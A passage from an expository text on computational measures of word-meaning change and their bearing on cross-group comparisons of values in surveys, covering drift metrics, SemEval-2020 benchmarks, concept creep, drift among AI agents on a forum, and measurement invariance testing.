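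In the invented example, the similarities of "broadcast" to "seed", "soil" and "newspaper" are 0.96, 0.60 and 0.28 in the early period and 0.28, −0.35 and 0.96 in the late one. The local score is 0.74. It needs no alignment, because each similarity compares two words from the same period.

The two measures respond to different changes. Across English, French and German, the global measure gave relatively higher scores to verbs and the local measure to nouns. "Actually", "must" and "promise", whose uses shifted gradually in ways linguists consider regular, changed more on the global measure. "Gay", "virus" and "cell", which acquired new uses through social or technological change, changed more on the local one. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that comparing the two scores helps distinguish cultural from linguistic change. The evidence is indirect, since it relies on nouns and verbs as stand-ins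 for cultural and linguistic change, along with six hand-picked words. "Cultural" change here is also broad enough to include the invention of the mobile phone, so a high local score is not a sign that people's values have changed.

Both measures give a word a single vector per period, even if it has several senses. Newer language models such as BERT produce contextual embeddings, with a separate vector for each occurrence of a word in its sentence. A word then has a set of vectors A from the first period and a set B from the second. The standard score is average pairwise distance (APD), the mean cosine distance δ over every pair with one member from each period:

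APD(A, B) = (1 / |A||B|) · Σ_a Σ_b δ(a, b)

*Rethinking Metrics for Lexical Semantic Change Detection* (Goworek and Dubossarsky, 2026) compares it with three other measures. Prototype distance (PRT) averages each set into one vector and measures the distance between the two. Average minimum distance (AMD) matches each occurrence with the most similar one from the other period and averages the distances. Its symmetric version (SAMD) takes equal numbers of occurrences from both periods and uses each only once.

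The choice matters more than the similar names suggest. Suppose a word has two senses whose vectors are at right angles, and all occurrences of one sense have the same vector. The scores for three possible histories are:

| History of the word | APD | PRT | AMD | SAMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both senses equally common, no change | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| First sense falls from 90% of uses to 10% | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
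| Second sense appears and reaches 20% of uses | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

APD gives the unchanged word a higher score than the word that acquired a new sense. PRT barely detects the new sense, and AMD does not detect a complete reversal in which sense dominates. Real vectors are less tidy, but any claim that one word drifted more than another depends on the metric.

### Testing the scores against human judgements

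Researchers check whether drift scores track changes in meaning by comparing them with human judgements. The most influential test is SemEval-2020 Task 1, a competition that attracted 186 entries from 33 teams. It covers English, German, Swedish and Latin, with texts from two periods for each language. The English texts date from 1810–1860 and 1960–2010. Annotators read pairs of sentences containing the same word and rated how closely related the two uses were. The organisers used these ratings to group the uses into senses, then calculated how much the mix of senses differed between the periods. In the main task, systems rank the words by how much they changed and are graded by the Spearman correlation between their ranking and the human one, which is 1 if the rankings are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated.

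*ReFRAME or Remain* (Phan-Tat, Heylen and colleagues, 2026) lists the English results. The best competition entry it lists scored 0.436, a baseline that used simple counts scored 0.022, and XL-LEXEME, a model from 2023, scored 0.757. Developers trained XL-LEXEME on pairs of sentences to recognise whether a word has the same sense in both, and this training carries over well to finding changes between periods.

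CALE, a later family of models, extends this training to pairs of different words that may express the same concept. Liétard and Loiseau (2025), in *CALE*, compared it with XL-LEXEME on newer and partly larger datasets, using APD throughout:

| Language | Words tested | XL-LEXEME | CALE built on XLM-R | CALE built on XL-LEXEME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 46 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| German | 50 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
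| Spanish | 100 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Italian | 26 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Latin | 40 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Swedish | 44 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

Most differences between the models are not statistically significant. The differences between languages are much larger, and no model is of much use in Latin.

Changing the metric can also raise the scores. Goworek and Dubossarsky tested XL-LEXEME in seven languages, including Norwegian and Chinese. Its average correlation was 0.635 using APD and 0.643 using PRT, but 0.694 using SAMD after they reduced the vectors to their main dimensions. In the most recent comparison, Ezoe and Hisano's *Coupled Usage–Sense Processes* (2026) reported 0.746 in English and 0.815 in German with a new method, CUSP. APD reached 0.706 in English in their study and 0.79 in Liétard and Loiseau's, although both used XL-LEXEME vectors and 46 English words. Ezoe and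 Hisano first removed the direction in which their vectors varied most, which may explain the difference.

Researchers can also ask a chatbot model which senses a word has in a set of texts. In *The BD-LSC Dataset* (2026), which covers slang and standard usage, GPT-4o, prompted with a few worked examples, identified the senses exactly in 88% to 91% of cases, depending on the period. BERT-large did so in 77% to 90%.

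### Weaknesses of the benchmark

Phan-Tat, Heylen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Evaluator*, argue that SemEval-2020 is a less reliable benchmark than its popularity suggests, partly because of problems with its data. The texts contain many scanning errors, including 212 garbled words in a sample of 100 lines from the older Swedish texts. Some words in the English texts are labelled with the wrong part of speech, so that "landing" in "without landing" is treated as the noun "land". The human ratings are also uncertain, with agreement between annotators at about 0.52 for English. According to the official answers, the German word *Seminar* neither gained nor lost a sense, but Phan-Tat and colleagues found strong evidence that its meaning had shifted from a university department to the courses taught there.

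The test is also small, with 31 to 48 words per language. With 37 English words, a correlation of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.21 to 0.71, and XL-LEXEME's 0.757 has one of about 0.57 to 0.87 by the same formula. Ezoe and Hisano report an interval of 0.536 to 0.883 for English. XL-LEXEME's lead over the 2020 entries is therefore probably real, but the newest methods are too close together to rank.

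For research on values, the definition of change is a bigger problem. The organisers counted a word as changed if it gained, lost or redistributed distinct senses. Phan-Tat and colleagues consider this too narrow, since meanings often change gradually, without sharp boundaries between senses. If speakers slowly extended "violence" from beatings to insults and evictions, annotators might well rate all these uses as closely related, so the word would count as nearly stable. Respondents A and B differed in this kind of way. A high score on the benchmark is therefore not evidence that a method can detect a difference in coverage.

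Good results on selected words also don't guarantee good results on a whole vocabulary. Goworek and Dubossarsky cite work by Umarova and colleagues, who applied such systems to full vocabularies and found that many of the highest-scoring words had changed topic or domain rather than meaning. Hamilton and colleagues had already found this problem when they used three methods to list the ten English words that had changed most between the 1900s and the 1990s. Seven of the words on word2vec's list had genuinely changed in meaning, compared with four on SVD's and one on PPMI's. "Romance" was on word2vec's list because some scanned novels included advertisements on their covers. Hamilton and colleagues used a fiction collection for this test because scientific terms dominated the results from Google's general book collection, whose mix of books had changed.

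### Shuffled corpora and the "laws" of semantic change

Drift scores can be above zero even when nothing has changed. Hamilton and colleagues proposed two laws from six collections of texts in four languages. Under the law of conformity, frequent words change more slowly, at a rate that falls as a power of their frequency. Under the law of innovation, words with many senses change faster than other words of the same frequency. Dubossarsky and colleagues had earlier proposed a third, the law of prototypicality, under which words typical of their semantic group change less.

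In *Outta Control*, Dubossarsky, Weinshall and Grossman (2017) tested all three laws, including their own, on data in which no change was possible. They shuffled short word sequences from Google's collection of English fiction across the decades, so that each "decade" contained the same mixture of old and new text and any remaining drift had to be an artefact. All three laws reappeared in the shuffled data, according to the *Survey of Computational Approaches to Lexical Semantic Change* (2018). In a talk, Dubossarsky (2020) reported a correlation between frequency and measured change of −0.748 in the real corpus and −0.747 in the shuffled one.

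The cause is sampling error. Estimates of a word's contexts are less accurate with 50 occurrences than with 50,000, so a rare word's vector differs more from one sample to the next, and the score includes this difference as if it were change. Dubossarsky and colleagues also proved that count-based vectors inherently depend on word frequency. In a second control, they drew 30 samples from 1999 alone. The scores were lower than for the real historical data but still clearly above zero.

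Frequency may still have an effect. *Outta Control* found that the amount of variation explained by frequency differed by 8% between the real and shuffled corpora, and concluded that the effect might be real but much weaker than Hamilton and colleagues had reported. *Word Embeddings* (2020) argues that part of the problem is instability in the vectors. Averaging over several aligned models reduces that instability, and the real corpus then gives clearly different results from the shuffled one.

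Drift scores for the words in a questionnaire need the same kind of control. If "benevolence" has a drift of 0.3 and "good" has a drift of 0.1, the difference may be due only to "benevolence" being rarer. Researchers can randomly split the texts from a single period in half, measure the drift between the halves, and count only drift above this baseline as change. Each word needs its own baseline because the baseline depends on frequency.

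### When a change of attitude changes the contexts

Even with better data and controls, a word's embedding would reflect people's opinions of a thing as well as what the word refers to, because it is based on the words that appear nearby. If people begin to condemn something they used to praise, its name will appear near different words, and its vector will move even if the name still refers to the same thing.

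Rudolph and Blei found examples in speeches from the US Senate between 1858 and 2009. For each period, they listed the words whose vectors were most similar to that of a chosen word:

| Word | Some neighbours in 1858 | Some later neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| prostitution | punishing, immoral, illegitimate, riotous | servitude, harassment, intimidation, trafficking (1990) |
| values | fluctuations, currencies, depreciation | sacred, principles, virtues (2000) |
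| unemployment | deplorable, destitution, distressing | rate, forecasts, economists (2000) |

Senators kept using "prostitution" to mean the sale of sex, but how they spoke about it changed. In 1945 the word's neighbours in the embedding still included "vile" and "indecent". By 1990 its neighbours suggested concern about people being harmed. Rudolph and Blei describe this as a judgemental stance turning into concern over a social issue. A value questionnaire is meant to detect this kind of change.

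In 1858 senators mostly used "values" to mean prices and sums of money, while in 2000 they mostly used it to mean moral principles, though both senses existed throughout. A question about "your values" would therefore be ambiguous regardless of how much anyone cares about morality.

Rudolph and Blei measured drift as the straight-line distance between a word's first and last vectors. A high score does not necessarily mean that a word's definition changed. "Values" was among the 16 words with the highest scores, but so was "unemployment", whose definition had stayed the same. The highest score, 3.09, went to "Iraq", a name whose neighbours in the embedding changed from other countries and regions to "terror" and "Saddam".

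Senators used the word "prostitution" an average of once per two-year period, and not at all in two thirds of the periods. The model filled these gaps by interpolation. A word's list of neighbours can also change because the neighbours' own vectors have moved. The example shows how a change of attitude can appear in an embedding, but it is weak evidence of how opinion in the Senate changed.

A word's measured associations can change because people write about different topics, even if its meaning stays the same. SVD ranked "male" among the ten most changed English words of the twentieth century, but Hamilton and colleagues judged that its meaning had not changed and attributed the result to new discussions of gender equality. Kutuzov and colleagues describe a study in which "sleep" acquired more negative associations between the 1960s and the 1990s because people wrote more about sleep disorders.

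Researchers also use the same vectors to measure attitudes deliberately. *Compass-aligned Distributional Embeddings for Studying Semantic Differences across Corpora* (2020) describes one line of work that compares a word's vectors across texts to find changes in meaning, and another that uses sets of words to find biases, such as ethnic and gender stereotypes. If a group's name moves closer to words of praise, researchers using the first approach can interpret that movement as semantic drift, while those using the second can interpret it as a decline in prejudice.

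### Why drift cannot be subtracted from a value score

It may seem natural to correct a comparison of values by measuring how far the key word has drifted and subtracting a suitable amount. Suppose the difference between two groups' scores is D = V + M, where V comes from their values and M from the word's meaning. The drift score *s* responds to both:

s = a·M + b·V

The factors *a* and *b* express how strongly each kind of difference affects the vectors. Topic and sampling error also contribute, but the problem arises even without them.

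Suppose D is 2 points on the ten-point scale, *a* and *b* are both 0.2, and *s* is 0.4. These numbers fit a pure difference in meaning (M = 2, V = 0), a pure difference in values (M = 0, V = 2) and any mixture that adds up to 2. A researcher who converts drift into scale points by multiplying it by 5 would subtract 2 from D and conclude that the groups' values are identical, even if the whole difference were in values.

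If *a* and *b* were different and both known, the two equations would have a unique solution. To estimate them, researchers would need words whose meaning changed while attitudes stayed the same, and words for which the opposite happened. They would also have to assume that the estimates from those words apply to "violence" or "fairness". None of the benchmarks provides these estimates, because their human ratings cover only whether uses of a word are related in meaning.

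A change in coverage can raise or lower an answer, but a drift score is a distance and cannot be negative, so it also does not show whether to adjust B's answer up or down. B's answer was higher than A's because the three acts that only B called violence had ratings between 4 and 6. If both had rated those acts 1 instead, B's average would have been 9/7, or about 1.3, which is lower than A's 1.5. The drift score might be the same in both cases.

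Methods that examine individual uses can show how a word's use changed, which a single score can't. Ezoe and Hisano applied CUSP to about 258,000 uses of 60 legal terms in American court opinions. For each term, it found the decade with the largest change and retrieved passages typical of the uses that contributed to it. "Expectation" changed most between the 1960s and the 1970s. The earlier passages were about expecting payment or services, and the later ones were about the "reasonable expectation of privacy" that protects people from searches. Reading them shows that the word had taken on a technical legal use. CUSP detects only that the vectors moved, so the reader has to judge whether the cause was a new sense, a new topic or a new attitude.

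Sorting the uses of "values" by sense would solve much of the problem, because researchers could discard the passages about prices and compare only the moral ones. Sorting would not help with "prostitution", because the attitude changes while the sense stays the same. A model such as XL-LEXEME, which is trained to give similar vectors to uses with the same sense, would probably detect less of that change. But it would probably also detect less of the difference between A and B, whose uses of "violence" cover different things within what most dictionaries would treat as one sense.

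## How value words differ between eras and communities

Psychologists think the meanings of some words, including "violence", may have widened in recent decades. In 2016 the psychologist Nick Haslam introduced the term "concept creep" for the gradual expansion of harm-related concepts. *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization* lists his case studies as abuse, addiction, bullying, mental disorder, prejudice and trauma. *A Multidimensional Framework for Evaluating Lexical Semantic Change with Social Science Applications* (Baes, Haslam and Vylomova, 2024) includes violence in the same group. Other researchers have compared word use between languages, between online forums and among AI agents.

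### Words for harm since the 1970s

A concept creeps horizontally when people apply it to new kinds of things, and vertically when they apply it to milder ones. In the 1970s psychologists used "bullying" for aggression between children that was intentional, repeated and aimed at someone with less power. The word has since spread horizontally to adults in workplaces, shunning and online abuse, and vertically to acts that are unintentional, happen only once or are aimed at an equal or a superior. If researchers had asked people in both periods how justifiable bullying is, they would have been asking about different acts, and people might give more lenient answers today just because the word brings milder acts to mind.

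Haslam's first evidence was qualitative. Later studies of large text collections found horizontal widening in academic psychology for "addiction", "bullying" and "trauma", according to Baes and colleagues. The evidence for vertical creep is mixed. Researchers estimate it from the five words on either side of each use of a term, using ratings that Americans gave to 13,915 English words. Each word has a score from 1 to 9 for valence (how pleasant it makes the reader feel) and another for arousal (how agitated or excited). These combine into

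severity = (10 − valence) + arousal

A word with a valence of 2 and an arousal of 6 scores 14 for severity on a scale from 2 to 18. If people began to use "trauma" for milder experiences, the average severity of the words around it should fall.

It did fall in psychology abstracts. Xiao, Baes and colleagues (2023), in *Have the concepts of 'anxiety' and 'depression' been normalized or pathologized?*, expected the same for "anxiety" and "depression" between 1970 and 2018 but found the opposite. Pisl, Bucur and Podina (2025), in *Revisiting the Semantic Severity of Anxiety and Depression*, then examined the opening paragraphs of 4.7 million *New York Times* articles from 1970 to 2023. The trends in severity were:

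| Word | Psychology abstracts | General American texts | *New York Times* |
|---|---|---|---|
| trauma | fell | — | no clear trend |
| anxiety | rose | rose | no clear trend |
| depression | rose | rose | rose |

The increases probably came from a change of topic. "Disorder" and "symptom", which both have high severity scores, appeared near "anxiety" increasingly often in the psychology abstracts. Once Pisl and colleagues controlled for how closely each newspaper passage resembled writing about mental health, the year of publication no longer predicted the severity of "depression". The index is therefore a poor guide to what a word covers. An article about treating mild anxiety would contain "disorder" and "symptom" too, so severity could rise even while people applied "anxiety" to milder states.

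Baes and colleagues recommend measuring changes in a term's sentiment, intensity and breadth together. Sentiment is how positive or negative nearby words are on average. Intensity combines how emotionally arousing those words are with how often adjectives such as "severe" modify the term. Breadth is how varied the sentences containing the term are, measured by converting them into vectors with a language model and averaging the distances between the vectors. Horizontal creep should increase breadth, and vertical creep should reduce intensity.

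Researchers tracked "mental health" and "mental illness" in about 794,000 psychology abstracts and 245,000 general American texts from 1970 to 2016. Both terms broadened in meaning in psychology, but "mental health" narrowed in the general texts. The words around "mental illness" became more positive in the general texts and more negative in psychology.

However, "perception", the intended neutral comparison, changed as well. Its breadth increased in both collections, and each measure showed a significant trend for it in at least one collection. Some of the change in "mental health" may therefore reflect general changes in how people write. Greater breadth is also only indirect evidence that a term covers more things, because people can mention the same things in more varied sentences.

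### Moral sentiment since 1800

Xie, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues (2020), in *Text-based inference of moral sentiment change*, traced the moral tone of words over two centuries. They took word vectors for each decade from 1800 to 1999, computed from Google's collection of books. They also used the Moral Foundations Dictionary, which lists words for the good and bad sides of each of the five areas in the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. They averaged the vectors of the words in each category and compared other words with these averages:

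p(c | **q**) ∝ exp(−‖**q** − **m**_c‖)

Here **q** is the word's vector, **m**_c is the average vector for category *c*, and the double bars denote the straight-line distance between them. Suppose a word lies 1.0 from the average of the positive words and 1.5 from the average of the negative ones. The two exponentials are 0.37 and 0.22, so the probability that the word is positive is 0.37 / (0.37 + 0.22), or about 62%.

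Xie and colleagues tested the method by removing each dictionary word in turn and classifying it from the others. With vectors from the 1990s, the method distinguished positive from negative words 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It chose the right one of ten categories 59% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

The word "slavery" was close to neutral in the early 1800s and strongly negative by 2000, while "democracy" went from negative to positive. Among the 10,000 most frequent nouns, "propaganda" shifted fastest in the negative direction and "wage" fastest in the positive direction.

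The change for "slavery" fits a change in people's opinion of slavery. The method also shows "gay" becoming morally relevant, but in the 1800s the word meant something like "spirited", and it came to refer to homosexuality only in the 1930s. The method produces the same kind of curve whether people changed their opinion of a subject or the word came to refer to a different subject. Xie and colleagues leave the interaction between moral sentiment and changes of meaning to future research.

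The method also has no fixed reference point, because the researchers recalculate the category averages for each decade. It measures a word's position relative to the other moral words of its time, so the curves would stay flat if the whole moral vocabulary shifted together. The dictionary words remained about equally distinguishable across the two centuries, which shows that they kept their relative positions but does not rule out a shared shift.

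In a further analysis of 606 nouns, abstract words gained moral relevance faster than concrete ones, and the effect disappeared when the researchers shuffled the decades. The ten nouns that gained moral relevance fastest included "righteousness", "authorities" and "individuality", and value questionnaires use many words like these.

### Between languages

When researchers translate a questionnaire, they rely on each word meaning the same as its translation. Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020), in *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment*, tested this for 1,010 everyday meanings in 41 languages. For each word, they found the 100 nearest neighbours in one language's embedding, translated them, and checked whether the translations were similarly close to the word's counterpart. For example, "beautiful" has a similarity of 0.55 to "colourful" and 0.53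 to "love" in English, while the French "beau" has a similarity of only 0.22 to "multicolore" and 0.32 to "aimer". A word's alignment is the correlation between the two sets of similarities, averaged over both directions of translation.

Even two collections of English texts reached an average alignment of only 0.53, so scores well below 1 are normal. Quantity, time and kinship were the best-aligned of 21 subject areas, and many of their words scored between 0.49 and 0.84. The worst-aligned were "the house", "basic actions and technology", and "motion". "Emotions and values" ranked seventh from the bottom, just below "social and political relations". "Sad" scored 0.32 and "move" 0.14.

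Thompson and colleagues think that numbers and family terms align well because they belong to tightly organised systems. Anyone who counts in tens has to relate "five" to "ten" in much the same way, but no comparable system fixes how "beautiful" relates to "delicate". Alignment scores for individual words are rough, though. Across 201 Dutch–English pairs, they correlated at only 0.33 with people's ratings of how similar the two words were in meaning.

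Word meanings aligned more closely between societies with similar cultures, as measured by 92 non-linguistic traits. This held after the researchers allowed for geographical distance and shared linguistic history. It makes values harder to compare, because translations are least reliable between the societies whose values are likely to differ most. But the link was strongest for food and drink and not statistically significant for words about emotion, so it may be weak for value words.

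A translation can also apply to the right cases but have a different tone. People rate the English word "impressed" as clearly positive, whereas Italians rate "impressionato" as more negative.

Thompson and colleagues found no relationship between how concrete a word is and how well its meaning aligns across languages, but Lewis, Cahill and colleagues (2023) found one in *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages*. They sorted words into ten groups by concreteness and measured how similar the distances between words were across 35 languages. The distances were more similar in the more concrete groups, with a correlation of 0.82 between concreteness and similarity in Wikipedia articles.

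Lewis and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the choice of words and comparisons. They sampled 10,000 words from the whole vocabulary and compared each with all the others, while Thompson and colleagues used a shorter list and compared each word only with its near neighbours. This matters because the same words tend to cluster together across languages, but the relations between clusters tend to differ. For example, "fair" could be near "just" in two languages but closer to words about religion or money in one of them. The larger sample is probably the better guide to abstract value words. But the 0.82 correlation between concreteness and alignment is across ten group averages, so it may be weaker for individual words.

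Wikipedias in different languages also cover different topics. Lewis and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on English essays that 38,500 people from the same language backgrounds had written for a language test, from a shared set of prompts. The correlation with concreteness was almost as high, at 0.78. Essays by people with the same first language also resembled one another more than essays by people with different ones, even among high-scoring essays. Giving everyone a questionnaire in English may therefore not remove the differences between their languages.

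### Within one language

People who share a language use most words in much the same way. *Semantic Variation in Online Communities of Practice* (Del Tredici and Fernández, 2018) compared six Reddit forums, three about programming and three about football, with Reddit as a whole. Most words shifted little or not at all, but a few had a special use in just one forum, even when other forums discussed the same sport. For the ten words most distinctive of Manchester United fans, replacing the general Reddit vector with the fans' own raised a language model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word, by a median of 56%. The same replacement raised perplexity by only 6% for ten words that had barely shifted.

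Many differences in how communities use words come from jargon. Lucy and Bamman (2021), in *Characterizing English Variation across Social Media Communities with BERT*, sorted the uses of about 13,000 words and symbols into senses across 474 Reddit communities. "Python" means a spacecraft in a video game forum, and "nap" stands for "non-aggression principle" in a libertarian one. A questionnaire writer could easily avoid such words. Differences in what an ordinary word such as "violence" covers are harder to avoid, and sorting uses into senses would tend to miss them.

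*Dialectograms* (Enggaard, Lohse and colleagues, 2023) came closer to studying words that matter for values. It compared more than a million comments from Reddit's main Democratic and Republican forums, written between 2011 and 2022. Three measures of how differently the forums used a word each produced a list of 25 words. The lists overlapped little, and no word appeared on all three. Most of the political words were names of parties and politicians, but the lists also included "liberal", "conservative", "progressive" and "race".

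The researchers found that "Republican" appeared with words about candidates in the Republican forum and with insults such as "filth" and "treasonous" in the Democratic one. Republicans connected "juvenile" with violence and arrest, while Democrats connected it with bail and reform of the justice system. "Suppression" was mainly about censorship for Republicans and about electoral districts and legislatures for Democrats. Both sides presumably agree on who counts as a juvenile, so they differ there in attitude or topic. "Suppression" is a more serious problem for a survey, because the two groups could take a question about it to mean different acts.

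Even within one community, individuals may differ in how widely they apply words for harm. *Development and validation of the Harm Concept Breadth Scale* introduces a scale for measuring this. It also describes how the political left often sees society's growing attention to harm as wider moral concern, while the right often sees it as over-sensitivity. If this breadth varies with politics, a survey comparing left and right on "harm" would have the same problem as the comparison between A and B.

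### Among AI agents

MoltBook is an online forum where all the participants are AI agents, most of them running on models such as Claude, Gemini and Llama. *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities* (Lin, Chang and colleagues, 2026) measured weekly changes in MoltBook's vocabulary over eight weeks. It compared them with changes over eight weeks of Reddit and in monthly data from 19 years of PTT, a Taiwanese discussion board.

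| Forum | Average drift | Overlap of nearest neighbours | Autocorrelation of drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoltBook (AI agents) | 0.226 | 0.268 | 0.167 |
| Reddit (people) | 0.120 | 0.384 | 0.313 |
| PTT (people) | 0.111 | 0.332 | 0.622 |

Drift is the cosine distance between a word's vectors in consecutive periods. Overlap is the number of nearest neighbours a word keeps from one period to the next, divided by the number of distinct neighbours it has across both periods. Autocorrelation measures how well a word's drift in one period predicts its drift in the next. On MoltBook, autocorrelation was no higher than when the researchers shuffled the weeks.

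Lin and colleagues suggest that human communities build conventions that limit later changes, whereas conversations on MoltBook do not update the models behind the agents. "Crustafarian", for example, originally meant a follower of a religion that agents had founded on the site. Within weeks, its neighbouring words had shifted from the movement's vocabulary to words such as "scripture" and "taoism".

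The twofold difference in drift is uncertain. Lin and colleagues did not test whether the difference between MoltBook and Reddit was statistically significant, and the eight weeks they studied were MoltBook's entire history. A new human forum about AI-assisted programming had a higher drift of 0.461 in its first eight weeks, though Lin and colleagues think the forum's rapid growth inflated that figure. MoltBook's drift was also unusually high in shuffled data, so part of the gap comes from more varied writing at any one time. The gap was smaller with XL-LEXEME, the model trained to recognise word senses, which gave a drift of 0.093 for MoltBook and 0.081 for Reddit.

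These figures provide little evidence about value words specifically. Drift and overlap are averages over thousands of words, while the autocorrelation and XL-LEXEME figures cover at most a few hundred of the words that drifted most on each forum. The forum does not change the models' weights, so an agent that answers a questionnaire elsewhere would not carry over the forum's usage. The drift matters more if researchers infer the agents' values from their posts or question them within a discussion.

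### Which questions are most exposed

None of these studies asked people which acts they count as violence or unfairness, so the results cannot be used to correct a score. They are more useful for deciding which questions to check first.

In comparisons across decades, the most suspect survey items name a type of harm but let respondents decide what it includes, such as "Violence against other people" in the World Values Survey. Across languages, the most suspect items use abstract words, such as "unfairly" in the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, especially when the cultures are distant. Within one country, the clearest risk comes from party names and political labels such as "liberal", because respondents may react to the group instead of answering about the value.

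Numbers, units of time and family terms keep their meaning best across languages, so the numbered answer scale is unlikely to be the main problem. Items that describe a specific act between specific people vary less in meaning than those that name a general harm, but they can still vary. The survey's item about a man beating his wife contains a family term, which probably translates well, and a verb for a physical action. Verbs were among the worst-aligned parts of speech in Thompson and colleagues' data, and respondents in two countries may differ over whether a single slap counts as "beating".

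## Measurement invariance and how it is tested

Corpus studies suggest which questions to check, and psychologists have methods for checking them with the answers themselves. They test for measurement invariance, the condition that respondents with the same latent trait have the same distribution of answers whatever group they belong to:

P(y | θ, g) = P(y | θ)

Here *y* is the answer, θ the trait and *g* the group. Once we know a respondent's trait level, also knowing their group should not help us predict their answer. *Measurement invariance in the social sciences* (Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues, 2022) explains that invariance makes scores comparable, whether or not they are equal. If one group really is more tolerant of violence, its scores should be higher.

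Researchers often compare groups without testing for measurement invariance. Leitgöb and colleagues cite a 2014 review which found that a very small share of comparative studies in the social sciences tested for it. *The Dire Disregard of Measurement Invariance Testing in Psychological Science* (2023) reports that the tests are also rare in psychology and that violations are frequent.

### The factor model

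Most tests use a factor model, which treats each answer as a straight-line function of the trait:

y_ij = ν_jg + λ_jg θ_i + ε_ij

The answer of respondent *i* in group *g* to item *j* is the sum of an intercept ν, a loading λ multiplied by the respondent's trait level, and random error ε. The intercept is the expected answer when the trait is 0, and the loading is the number of points by which the expected answer rises when the trait rises by 1. With an intercept of 2 and a loading of 1, a respondent whose trait level is 1.5 should answer 3.5 on average. The group's average answer to the item is ν_jg + λ_jg μ_g, where μ_g is the group's average trait level.

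Unlike Meyer and colleagues' equation for response bias, the factor model lets the intercept and the loading differ between groups, so a difference in meaning can appear in those parameters rather than as a difference in the trait.

### Configural, metric and scalar invariance

Researchers test invariance in steps, requiring more of the model to be equal across groups each time.

| Level | What must be equal across groups | What researchers can then compare |
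|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items measure which trait | No numbers yet |
| Metric | Also the loadings | How strongly the trait is associated with other variables |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Average trait levels |

Configural invariance fails if, for example, an item about ambition correlates with items about achievement in one country and with items about greed in another. The two countries' scores then measure different mixtures of things.

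Metric invariance is necessary for comparing associations. Suppose tolerance of violence falls by 1 point between the ages of 20 and 70 in two countries, but the loadings are 1 in the first country and 0.5 in the second. The average answer falls by 1 point in the first country and half a point in the second, so age seems to matter half as much in the second. A difference in what a word covers could lower a loading. If people count evictions as violence, their answers depend partly on their views about property and follow their tolerance of aggression less closely.

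Comparing averages requires scalar invariance, because a difference between intercepts changes the average answer even if the trait is the same. The full definition of invariance also requires the random errors to have the same distribution in each group. Researchers call this strict invariance, but they don't need it to compare averages.

To judge each step, a program estimates the intercepts, loadings and other parameters that best reproduce the averages and correlations in the data. Requiring parameters to be equal makes the data harder to match, so researchers check how much worse the fit becomes. They can use the chi-square difference test to check whether the fit worsens by more than sampling error would explain. In large samples this test rejects invariance over trivial differences, so researchers usually look at fit indices instead. For a perfect fit, the comparative fit index (CFI)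 is 1 and the root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) is 0.

By a common rule, a level of invariance holds if the CFI falls by no more than 0.01 and the RMSEA rises by no more than 0.015 compared with the previous level. *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness* (2026), which compares many countries, allows the CFI to fall by up to 0.02 and the RMSEA to rise by up to 0.03 at the metric step. A CFI drop of 0.015 at that step would therefore fail in one study and pass in another. *Structural Validity and Measurement Invariance of the Scale of Oral Health Outcomes* notes that there is no consensus on which indices or cut-offs are best.

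### One widened word in a four-item scale

Suppose researchers measure tolerance of aggression in an older and a younger generation with four items, each rated from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable). All the loadings are 1, and the average trait level is 0 in both generations. The younger generation also counts insults and evictions as violence, and finds them easier to justify than other violence. It therefore rates the item about violence 1.2 points higher than the older generation does at the same trait level.

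| How justifiable is ... | Intercept, older | Intercept, younger | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| beating a spouse? | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| punching a stranger? | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| slapping a child? | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| violence? | 2.0 | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| Average | 2.0 | 2.3 | 0.3 |

The average trait level is 0, so each item's intercept is also its average answer. The younger generation scores 0.3 points higher although both generations are equally tolerant. This error equals the change in the intercept divided by the number of items, so it is largest on short scales. The same intercept change in one item would shift the European Social Survey's two-item hedonism score by 0.6 points.

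The metric test would not detect the problem, because adding 1.2 to everyone's answer to the fourth item in one group changes neither the correlations between items nor the loadings. The scalar test would detect it, given enough respondents. If intercepts are equal, only a trait difference can explain a difference between the two generations' average answers. With equal loadings across items, a trait difference would raise all four averages by the same amount, which does not fit differences of 0, 0, 0 and 1.2. An increase of 0.3, for instance, would be too large for three items and 0.9 too small for the fourth.

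A failed test does not always mean the scores are biased. If the younger generation had also answered the item about punching 1.2 points lower for some unrelated reason, the two changes would have cancelled out in the average. But small changes in the same direction can add up to a large error.

### Why every comparison needs an anchor

It was easy to see which item had changed in this example because the table lists the true intercepts. Researchers have only the answers, and for any constant *c*

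ν_j + λ_j (μ + c) = (ν_j + λ_j c) + λ_j μ

Raising a group's average trait level by *c* changes the average answer to every item by the same amount as leaving the trait unchanged and raising each intercept by λ_j *c*. If all four intercepts in the younger generation rose by 1.2, the answers would look the same as if its tolerance had risen by 1.2. The data would still pass the scalar test, and interviewing more people would not help distinguish the two explanations.

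To rule out such shifts, researchers need an anchor item, the psychometric counterpart of the agreement that Davidson's interpreter has to assume. *Differential Item Functioning* (Wallin and Huang, 2026) distinguishes an invariant item, which works the same way for everyone, from an anchor item, which researchers only treat as if it did.

For the four items above, three different assumptions lead to three different conclusions:

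| Assumption | Trait difference | Intercept differences for the three specific acts | Intercept difference for "violence" | Total, ignoring signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The three specific acts are anchors | 0 | 0 each | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| "Violence" is the anchor | 1.2 | −1.2 each | 0 | 3.6 |
| The intercept differences average zero | 0.3 | −0.3 each | 0.9 | 1.8 |

All three rows reproduce the average answers perfectly. With the wrong anchor, the item that changed seems stable, and the three items that didn't change seem to have changed in the opposite direction.

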